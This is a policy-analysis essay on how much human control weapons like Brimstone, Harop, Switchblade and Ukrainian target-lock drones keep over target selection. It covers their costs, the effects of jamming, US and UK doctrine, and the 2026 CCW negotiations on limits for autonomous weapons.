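The RAF changed Brimstone before taking it to Afghanistan, although writers often link the redesign to that war and the rules there certainly shaped the requirement. In mid-2008 the Tornado was the aircraft that carried Brimstone on operations, and the RAF was flying it over Iraq. The Tornados were due to replace the Harriers at Kandahar in early 2009. *Britain Orders Dual Mode Brimstone Missiles* (Chuter, 2011) accordingly describes the requirement as one for aircraft in Iraq.

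Besides human control, the RAF wanted a missile that could hit more kinds of target. Torpy said the new seeker would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". Flight Lieutenant James Heeps, who flew the first sortie, welcomed a weapon that a Tornado crew could use against people and buildings as well as fast vehicles. The redesign is good evidence that the RAF wanted a person to select the target, but the published record does not show whether that mattered more than hitting things the old missile could not recognise.

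### Three modes in one missile

The converted missile can use the laser, the radar or both. MBDA now describes these as three modes and names the kind of target each suits. The last two columns below apply the categories used earlier.

| Mode | Intended target | Who selects | What the crew gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser only | Static objects that reflect little or no radar | The person holding the laser on the target | Freedom to turn away, and use through thick cloud or smoke |
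| Laser and radar | Fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings | The person holding the laser on the target | The same, though the radar helps the missile to follow the vehicle |
| Fire-and-forget | Several targets at once | The missiles, if the crew has given them an area to search | Knowledge of which object each missile will hit |

The second mode makes sensible use of both sensors. The operator marks the chosen vehicle with the laser, and the radar tracks it as it moves. The operator also keeps some control after launch, because moving the laser spot to empty ground can draw a laser-guided missile away from the target. How well this works in the combined mode depends on which sensor guides the missile in its last seconds, which MBDA's datasheet does not specify.

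The conversion kept the old radar-only search, and the crew chooses between modes from the cockpit. Think Defence observes that every version of Brimstone has added capabilities without removing any. The missile therefore still has an autonomous mode in a campaign whose rules require a person to identify each target. Orders keep the crew from using that mode, but they can be changed to allow it.

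Testers have continued to use that mode. In early 2016 an RAF test squadron fired 11 Brimstone 2 missiles, an improved version, at the China Lake range in California. Some shots used both sensors and others used the radar alone. Ten succeeded, and one failed because it was fired at very short range, which gave the seeker too little time to acquire its target. In separate trials from an Apache helicopter, the missiles flew with the laser, with both sensors and in a fully autonomous radar mode, against tanks and pickup trucks. The continued testing suggests that Britain had not given up on autonomous search.

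### The price of adding an operator

The laser added little to the missile's cost on any of the figures given to Parliament. In February 2010 Quentin Davies, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the original missile system had cost £370 million to develop and the dual-mode version about £10 million, which is less than 3 per cent as much. The comparison is rough, because £370 million was also the value of the 1996 contract, which covered production as well as development. The programme as a whole cost more. In a 1999 answer to Parliament, *Brimstone and Storm Shadow Programmes*, Spellar estimated it at £793 million, and the forecast in a 2002 answer was £809 million.

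The procurement minister Peter Luff told Parliament in May 2011 that the ministry had ordered the conversion of 150 standard missiles the previous December. Chuter gives the cost as £35,000 to £45,000 per missile, or £5.3 million to £6.8 million for the batch. Conversion normally took six to nine months. MBDA had delivered 500 dual-mode missiles in total by February 2012, according to Al Defaiya's *MBDA Delivers the 500th Dual Mode Brimstone Missile* (2012).

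The price of a complete missile is harder to establish. In 2011 the ministry gave Parliament a book value of £175,000, which included development costs. In 2015 the defence minister Philip Dunne refused to give a unit cost or the size of the stockpile, citing commercial interests and the security of the armed forces (Dunne 2015, *Guided Weapons*). A later answer put the cost of the 230 Brimstones that Britain fired in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and mid-September 2016 at £18.7 million, or about £81,000 each. A government announcement, *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*, promised "hundreds" of weapons. If that meant at least 200, each cost no more than £70,000. The two lower figures probably exclude development costs.

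Cost was a minor obstacle. Britain paid roughly a fifth to a quarter of the missile's book value for each conversion, far less than the price of a new weapon. The delay mattered more, because converting a missile takes at least six months, which is too slow for a sudden crisis. The RAF nearly faced this problem in Libya.

### What crews gained and lost over Libya

Someone has to see the vehicle and keep a laser on it while the missile flies, either the Tornado crew using its targeting pod or a soldier on the ground with another laser. Thick cloud, smoke or dust can interrupt the beam, but they have little effect on Brimstone's radar. One laser marks one target at a time, so a crew facing a company of tanks has to attack them in turn. The RAF had wanted to spare its crews these burdens over Germany. They were bearable in Afghanistan because the Taliban had little that could reach a Tornado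 at medium height and targets tended to appear one or two at a time.

Libya in 2011 was closer to the war that Brimstone's designers had expected. A RAND study quoted by Think Defence found that armour and moving targets were the norm from the start of the campaign. Tornado crews still preferred the laser version. They fired so many that stocks fell to single figures at one point, while large numbers of the standard missile remained in store. The RAF first fired the standard missile in combat in the Sebha salvo in September, about six months into the campaign.

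This is some of the best evidence that crews themselves valued human selection, since they often faced the targets the original missile was built for. It is not conclusive, because the rules of engagement may have left them no choice, and a missile that can also hit a building or a pickup truck is more useful to a crew that does not know what targets it will meet.

A strike on 2 July 2011 shows what the operator could add. A government T-55 tank was sheltering from air attack in an alleyway in the Jebel Nafusa area, and a single dual-mode Brimstone destroyed it without damaging the buildings around it, according to Think Defence. The radar seeker might well have recognised the tank, but it could not have judged whether the houses on either side were occupied. The missile's small warhead also helped limit the damage, as it would have if the missile had searched for the tank without an operator's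 guidance.

The best-known figure from the campaign is a 98 per cent success rate. Defense Media Network gives it for more than 120 missiles, without naming a source. It probably comes from the head of the RAF, Sir Stephen Dalton, who said that between 98.3 and 98.7 per cent of the Brimstones fired in Libya "did exactly what we expected". The Commons Defence Committee's *Operations in Libya* (2012) is the usual reference for that statement.

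With 120 missiles, the rate would mean about two failures. But a missile that flew perfectly into the wrong truck could also have done what its crew expected, so the rate measures reliability and not the choice of target. The figure comes from the service that used the weapon. Think Defence counts only one miss in 31 shots at China Lake in 2005 for the original missile, which had no laser. The laser's main contribution, for which there is no percentage, was to let a person decide what the missile should hit.

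The RAF later found a way to reduce the exposure of aircrew. In 2014 it took part in trials of Brimstone on the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew controls it from the ground by satellite. Brimstone scored nine hits in nine firings. In two of the harder tests, trucks crossed the missile's path at 70 miles an hour, and Al Defaiya's *MBDA Demos Brimstone Missile on MQ-9 Reaper* (2014) reports that crews at times tracked targets by hand over the satellite link. A truck at that speed covers about 31 metres every second, so even a short delay on the link can leave the laser spot behind the vehicle, an error the missile's radar helps to correct.

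A Reaper crew risks no lives in the air but depends on a communications link that a Tornado crew does not need. Britain is extending this arrangement to Protector, the RAF's successor to Reaper. On 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on the aircraft.

### Harop, Spike, Switchblade and LOCAAS

Other designers brought the operator in by different routes, and the decisions they handed over were not always the same.

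Israel Aerospace Industries made one of the larger changes when it developed Harop from Harpy. When Harpy attacks, nobody sees what is beside the antenna. Harop carries cameras and sends video over a two-way radio link to an operator on the ground, who searches for the target, identifies it, approves the attack and can call it off. The school that worried Sharkey could now appear on the operator's screen before impact if the camera captures it, but the operator would still have to recognise it.

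The operator also gives Harop a wider choice of targets. Harpy loses a radar that switches off, while a Harop operator can keep watching the vehicle that carries it, or attack a vehicle that never carried one. But an operator can control Harop only within radio range, however long it can fly, and somebody has to attend to each munition during its attack. Harpies need no such attention after launch, even when a battery launches several. Some published descriptions also credit Harop with a radar-homing mode that needs no operator. If they are right, its designers did much as MBDA did, adding human selection while keeping the older method.

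Spike, a family of missiles from the Israeli company Rafael, lets the gunner choose between two procedures for each shot. The gunner can lock the missile on a tank before launch and leave it to fly there alone, or keep watching through the camera in its nose and change the aim on the way, which Rafael calls "fire, observe and update". A person selects the tank in both cases, but the second procedure gives the gunner time to reconsider. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the gunner can steer the missile to open ground.

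On the medium-range versions, a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the missile carries the picture and the commands. The fibre is immune to radio jamming but limits range, and a gunner who wants to keep correcting the aim has to stay at the controls until impact. The launcher can stand behind a hill because the gunner sees through the missile's camera. The longest-range versions use a radio link instead, which lets them fly much further but can be jammed. The British Army used one of these, under the name Exactor, in the same wars in which the RAF could not use Brimstone's autonomous search.

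Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, has relied on an operator rather than its seeker to select targets from the start. The smaller Switchblade 300 is a tube-launched munition used mainly against people and light vehicles, while the later Switchblade 600 is large enough to attack tanks. A soldier watches the camera picture on a handheld controller, selects a target and commits the munition to the attack. The abort function lets the soldier call off an attack already approved, send the munition round again and choose another target.

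Using that power takes time, which Switchblade allows by flying slowly. The 300 cruises at about 100 kilometres an hour and needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. A supersonic Brimstone covers the same distance in less than half a minute, which leaves a person little chance to notice a bus and react. Switchblade's low speed also gives its target more time to drive into cover or leave. The soldier needs a working radio link to call off the attack, and a crew that has lost the video may not know there is a reason to do so.

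The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) would have been a small jet-powered munition with a laser radar that measured the shape of objects on the ground. It was originally meant to search autonomously, but the designers later added a data link through which a person could approve or redirect an attack. The seeker would still have searched and suggested an identification, but a person viewing the result, possibly from far away, would have selected the target.

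This transfer of control was more modest than Harop's, but it still fit poorly with the concept. An air force would have released these munitions in large numbers, deep in enemy territory, so that nobody had to attend to each one. A link also makes the munition more expensive, which matters for a weapon meant to be low-cost, and a small group of operators may have to judge many images in a short time. The cancellation of LOCAAS can't be attributed to concerns about autonomous targeting alone, since American forces have ended many munition projects because of money or changing needs.

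| Munition | Decision given to the operator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-mode Brimstone | Which object to hit, with correction in flight | Someone must keep the target in view, and each laser marks one target at a time |
| Harop | Search, identification, selection and calling off the attack | Control reaches only as far as the radio link, and each attack needs an operator |
| Spike, when the gunner keeps watching | Whether to keep or change the aim after launch | The gunner stays at the controls, and the fibre limits range |
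| Switchblade | Selection, and withdrawal of an approval already given | Slow flight and dependence on a radio link |
| LOCAAS with a data link | Approval or redirection after the seeker has found an object | A higher price, and links to many distant munitions |

Most of the weapons in the table depend on a radio link, but laser-guided Brimstone and fibre-guided Spike do not. Brimstone's command is the laser spot on the target, and Spike is connected to its operator by an optical fibre. Both need someone much closer to the fight than a Harop operator has to be. Moving the operator farther away makes them safer, but it also lengthens the connection and makes it harder to protect.

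The designs also differ in how informed an operator's choice is. A Tornado crew that has followed a truck for 20 minutes before marking it knows things that no picture from a munition's nose can show. If an operator receives one image from LOCAAS with a request for approval, and the image is poor or time is short, the operator selects the target only in a formal sense. People who want an operator to choose every target therefore need to specify what that operator must know, because otherwise a design could easily meet the demand by adding an approval button.

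### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy does not require an operator to choose every target. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on the use of AI by the armed forces, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance.

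All three of Brimstone's modes can satisfy this wording, even when the crew has set only the search limits for a salvo. The ministry's policy could therefore allow the kind of search that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan excluded, with commanders deciding when the context requires the crew to do more.

Critics object that the phrase sets no minimum. Article 36 had complained in 2013 that nobody could tell how little human control the ministry would accept, and the new wording does not settle this. It sets no limit on the search area or on the time between a person's last look at the ground and the strike, and it does not specify any surroundings in which a person must pick the individual target. An officer who sends a missile to search a town for an hour might call the involvement appropriate, and an outsider would have no published standard for disputing that. The law of war would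 still apply to the officer, as it did before 2022.

The ministry's approach has a reasonable defence. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a pilot over a village may have half an hour. A single threshold would either slow the ship's crew dangerously or be far too lax for the pilot. Armed forces also change their weapons, and where they use them, faster than governments rewrite policies.

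But a minimum need not be the same everywhere. A government could require a person to select each object wherever civilians are likely to be present, and allow a search within limits in open desert or at sea. The British rules for Iraq and Afghanistan seem to have done roughly this for two campaigns, and the RAF had a compliant missile 16 months after placing the contract. That is a fair answer to the objection that such a rule would be impossible to write or too expensive to follow. The British restriction, though, lasted only as long as the orders did. Less than three years after the first dual-mode sortie, the RAF fired the original missile in a salvo near Sebha, and the 2022 wording would allow it to do so again.

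## The case that jamming makes autonomous attack necessary

Operators of Harop and Switchblade depend on a radio link, and for years few enemies could interfere with one. There was little or no electronic warfare in Iraq and Afghanistan. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone for such conditions, and the drone struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine from 2022. Kateryna Bondar describes this in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

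People who think autonomous attack is necessary argue that if a person must control every attack, an enemy can stop the attack by cutting the link to that person. The crew loses its munition, the tank survives to fire on other soldiers, and somebody has to risk trying again. An enemy that lets its own munitions choose targets avoids this problem, so on this view a force that insists on operator control loses soldiers by following a rule that the other side ignores.

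### How the link fails

Ukrainian forces rely heavily on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using live video from the drone's camera. Jammers disrupt the signals between pilot and drone with radio noise. According to Bondar, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wide areas. A pilot may therefore fly a drone for kilometres without trouble, then lose control of it within sight of the target. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones.

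Operators told Bondar that cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, says the share of drones that hit their targets keeps falling. He adds, in remarks quoted by Euromaidan Press, that developers are already planning for a front line where pilots have no connection to their drones. The case for autonomy is strongest if that forecast is right, because a pilot without a connection cannot steer the drone or choose its target in flight.

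### Target lock and onboard selection

Target lock deals with part of the jamming problem. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a tank and marks it while the video link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the tank from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, in *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, the drone stores an image of the target and can stay locked on even if the target moves. If the link then fails, the drone completes the attack without the pilot. This mode is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

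With onboard selection, the software also chooses the target, which makes the mode autonomous. Target lock and onboard selection both rely on image recognition and can run on the same small computer, so "AI targeting" may refer to either. If the link failed before anyone had marked a target, a drone with onboard selection would keep looking for one, while a drone with only target lock would have nothing to attack.

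The difference is less clear when the drone loses sight of the marked tank. If the tank passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the software might follow the tractor, even though a person approved an attack only on the tank.

The operator also cannot abort the attack after losing the link, but this period is often short. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres of jamming in about 11 seconds. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and immediately loses the link, the drone takes 36 seconds to reach the target. A bus could pull up beside the tank in that time, but the operator's judgement needs to stay correct no longer than on a long Brimstone shot.

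### How Ukrainian units describe it

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. According to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, he told Business Insider in 2026 that target lock is "very useful" because operators often lose the signal before impact. Russian jamming is one cause, and the design of the drones is another. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, but a steep dive can break the connection. Target lock keeps the drone on its target after the signal drops, whether or not jamming caused the loss.

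A pilot of the 58th Brigade with the call sign Mex described hitting a tank using such guidance. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," Mex said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI drones hunt the enemy* describes a strike on a Russian vehicle that a reconnaissance drone of the Khartiia Brigade had found. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered the attack, and the strike drone took off about 20 kilometres away. Its link was poor on the final approach, but its lock on the vehicle held, and other drones confirmed the hit.

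Volkov had decided to attack that vehicle before the strike drone took off. Zhluktenko likewise says that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable extent. These soldiers describe a way to carry out their own decisions, and none of them asks for a drone that decides for them.

### What the success rates measure

The best-known figures also come from Bondar's study. Drones that need constant manual control and a stable link succeed about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones that guide themselves over the last stretch about 70 to 80 per cent. With self-guiding drones, crews can often send one or two at a target instead of eight or nine. To be 90 per cent sure of at least one hit, a crew would need 15 drones if each had a 15 per cent chance, but only two if each had a 75 per cent chance, assuming one drone's failure does not make the next more likely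 to fail.

These are estimates from interviews, not trial results. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the guidance. Nobody seems to have published a fair test comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. "Success" is also a loose term. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable" distance of the point they chose, so it may hit a tank without destroying it.

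The gain depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar says the guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, although the midpoints of the two ranges imply a factor of five. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so their success rate would rise by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from helping average pilots with a difficult manoeuvre rather than from defeating jammers. New operators can learn to use the guidance in a day or less.

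Manufacturers give similar numbers. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. Shield AI sells the software, so his figure does not independently confirm Bondar's.

Like the 98 per cent reported for Brimstone in Libya, all these rates measure reliability and not the choice of target.

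### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026 a small drone chose its own target over a snow-covered test range in Sweden. The flight was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme and used onboard software from Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes how people and software divided the work.

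The drone attacked in autonomous mode. People set the mission and its limits, including a map, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone then detected several objects, identified and located them, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene.

The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence with its own computer. It is weaker evidence about jamming, because the team kept the link to the drone working for the entire flight. TechRadar concludes that detection, ranking and targeting can run without a data link, which is a reasonable inference about where the computing took place, but the flight did not test it. The standby pilot could presumably have stopped the attack, but could not do so if jamming cut the link, which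 is the situation used to justify the autonomous mode.

One successful attack on a range is also a small sample. TechRadar does not report the number of flights or errors, or whether the objects included civilian vehicles or decoys. BAE's own release about the three-day event does not mention the strike.

### The American doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it on 25 June in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions in current systems. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries'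 progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also cautions commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds them responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the fuller Bloomberg text published by NDTV. The official did not say which decisions are critical. The reply describes present practice, so it is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon. A munition with an autonomous mode would still need the senior review that Directive 3000.09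 requires, unless the update ordered in June removes that requirement.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to propose its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces, which may or may not choose their own targets.

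### Britain's review and its ministers' remarks

In late May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*) that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Carns did not name a weapon, but this fairly describes Brimstone's radar search.

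Carns insisted that all this was consistent with existing policy. The claim is plausible, since "context-appropriate human involvement" can mean setting limits before launch. The Financial Times reports that some officials want to go further and make human involvement optional. A senior British military official had warned in a lecture the previous December that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". War on the Rocks (2026) reports that a Russian drone with no human involvement killed three Ukrainian civilians in July.

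The newspaper connects this debate with a review of regulations that the government launched in February, but the review's official terms are much narrower. In its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asked for evidence about safety and operational rules that affect development, testing, manufacture, integration and deployment. None of the six questions is about who should select targets. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament on 8 July that the review aimed to ease the burden on industry and drive innovation, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. The review might help a weapon with an autonomous mode enter service sooner, but its published terms do not reopen the 2022 policy on human involvement.

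Pollard has since repeated that policy. He said, in an answer reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, that autonomous weapons could help British forces operate in contested environments, and that people must remain responsible for the use of force. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether weapons that choose their own targets kill more civilians than operators do.

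### Does a cut link justify letting the weapon choose?

Jamming is a strong reason to allow target lock. A person has already seen the tank, considered its surroundings and approved the attack, and little changes in open country during a few seconds without a link. If commanders required a live picture until impact, they would lose many drones for a small gain in control. But on a crowded street, people can walk into the danger area within seconds, so a commander there might reasonably require a link that lasts until impact.

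But target lock only works if the link survives until the operator has seen and marked the target. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, makes this point in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* ("The last 500 metres of the war"). The better the enemy's jammers protect a target, the better the link has to be for the operator to see it. If the link fails before the target is marked, what the drone needs depends on what people have already decided.

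| When the link fails | What a person has decided | What the drone needs to finish |
|---|---|---|
| After the pilot has marked a tank | To attack that tank | Target lock |
| On the way to a refinery or bridge | To attack an object at a known place | Navigation that works under jamming |
| On the way to a vehicle that another drone has just seen | To attack that vehicle | A search small enough to find only that vehicle |
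| On the way to an area where enemy vehicles may be moving | To attack a type of vehicle in that area | Onboard selection |

The software has to choose among targets that nobody has picked only in the last case. For the refinery, Bondar describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the camera view with stored satellite and terrain data. The third case repeats the problem of the tank column, and the answer depends on the age of the report and the size of the search area.

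Armed forces can also restore the link. Drones controlled through an optical fibre, which has no radio signal to jam, now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). For longer flights, the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment steers its Zozulia strike drones over satellite internet from control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*). Neither method works everywhere, because a fibre limits range and can snag, and a satellite connection can fail in a dive. Still, units under some of the heaviest jamming in the world have found ways to keep a person in control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have no alternative to autonomous attack.

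Jamming can also undermine the limits meant to make an autonomous mode safe, because a drone whose navigation is disrupted may search the wrong area. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, and Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory discussed in the Latvian military was that the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil site and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. The theory is unproven, but a commander could not have prevented such an error by carefully drawing a search area in Russia.

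An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives a similar warning about a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone. An error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians, so the expert would have an operator guide the drone to the target area before it starts to search. This precaution is sensible, but it again requires a link for most of the flight.

Designers can choose what a weapon does when its link fails. Blaze, an interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, tracks aircraft by itself, but a person confirms each attack and the interceptor destroys itself if it loses contact. The force then loses one interceptor. It would lose far more if the same rule applied to strike drones at the front, where links fail constantly, after an operator had locked on to a tank. Before lock-on, the force gives up a chance to find a target, and it may have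 other ways to look for one.

When jamming prevents a closer look at a target, a commander can still wait, send a fibre-guided drone or call off the mission. A supporter might answer that attackers have to verify a target only as far as is feasible, but those alternatives remain, and being unable to see a vehicle is no evidence that it is a tank.

Many who want weapons to choose their own targets have reasons other than jamming. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes target-lock modules, hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", The Kyiv Independent reports. One pilot cannot choose targets for 100 drones at once, however good the links are. The American doctrine cites speed, and Carns cites the enemy's lack of restraint. These arguments do not depend on jamming and need different evidence, above all on how often the software selects something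 it should not attack.

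## The case for new international limits

Campaigners for a treaty want states to act before anyone has measured how often targeting software goes wrong. Bode and Watts, who studied 24 loitering munitions, argued in 2023 that states had to give up "wait and see" because the weapons were spreading faster than diplomacy was progressing. By mid-2022 nearly 24 states made loitering munitions, up from fewer than ten in 2017. Of the 24 models in the study, 14 had target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models could stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours.

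These figures show what the munitions could attack but not who selected the targets. Bode and Watts accept that most manufacturers describe an operator who approves each strike. They worry about what armed forces will do under pressure if their own policy is the only restraint, so they want binding rules.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many of the states that back a treaty want states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people, and to limit how armed forces use the others. The coalition words the ban slightly differently, to cover weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Stop Killer Robots (2025) also wants a broad definition of autonomous weapons, so that the limits reach weapons that fall outside the ban.

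In this debate, an unpredictable weapon is one whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit. A weapon whose software kept learning in flight might be an example, because it could begin to accept objects as targets that it had never accepted in testing. The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited, so this part of the plan mostly restates an existing rule in terms that fit the technology.

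The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a new ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The phrase echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The proposed ban would apply even if everyone in the search area were an enemy soldier.

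The main argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that soldiers gain legal protection as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A sensor that looks for the shape or heat of a human body may still identify them as targets. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also expects them to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

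Tank crews can surrender too, so concerns about surrender count a little against weapons that search for armour. But a tank is built for war and does not become a civilian object between trips. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars, missiles and warships. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

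In its 2021 position, the ICRC also asks for other limits, on the search area, the duration and the number of attacks, and for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. It gives no figures for these limits. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft measures set no maximum area or search time, and gave this as a reason not to weaken them further. A treaty with this wording would leave open the gap that Article 36 found in British doctrine. Compliance with the ICRC's two additions would be easier to check, because an inspector with access to the software could establish whether a munition's target profile represents a person or a lorry.

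### The reply that existing law is enough

Russia opposed new limits at a September 2026 meeting to prepare the CCW's November conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate said that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that there was no convincing argument for more bans. The delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States also argues that existing law is enough.

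Their legal argument is sound but limited. If a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in a certain place, using it there is already illegal, and a weapon with no lawful use is illegal everywhere. A treaty that only repeated this would add little. The ICRC agrees, and says it wants its two additions so that the text does not "merely restate" the law. The dispute is over whether states should also give up some attacks that are lawful today.

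Opponents can point out, for example, that the ICRC's rule would forbid a weapon in autonomous mode from searching for a lorry full of shells, which is a military objective because of its use. An operator could still pick out the lorry and attack it in semi-autonomous mode, so the restriction is smaller than it sounds. It would matter most where jamming prevents the operator from seeing the lorry.

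One proposal in September called for humans to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, incoming threats may leave only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a fair criticism of the proposal's wording, but it does not defeat the ICRC's plan. The ICRC's delegate told the same meeting that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. The ICRC's list of permitted targets also includes missiles.

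India wants rules on the use and effects of these weapons and opposes a blanket ban on military AI, according to Outlook India (2026). Neither the ICRC nor the campaigners propose a ban that broad.

Russia's claim about advantages is harder to judge, since its delegate gave no examples. The claim is plausible for Brimstone when the alternative is a cluster bomb. But the ICRC would allow a missile that searches for tanks, so the example doesn't support the claim for weapons that search for people. If each state decides for itself what human control means, no state can easily show that another has failed to exercise it.

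### What the experts agreed in September

States drafted the text in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group consists mainly of government delegations and works by consensus. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired it from 2024 to 2026 and kept a single draft that he revised between rounds.

The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as one "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of the target beforehand. The draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and listed measures to achieve them:

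- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself
- timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or something similar
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

In January 2026 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that the chair had moved the passage on human judgement and control from the existing legal obligations to those specific to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which made it look more like a new duty. By August the text no longer included the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in a stricter form, limiting targets to "military objectives by nature".

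At the group's last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates reopened the central phrase, and "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". As a result, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying the old order encouraged people to read the phrase as continuous human control over the weapon. Britain's delegate also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

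The new wording need not change much. Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control. A state that wants more latitude could still argue that limits built into the software constitute the control, and that a person exercised the judgement long before launch. Israel's delegate came close to this argument by listing system design among the ways to exercise human judgement.

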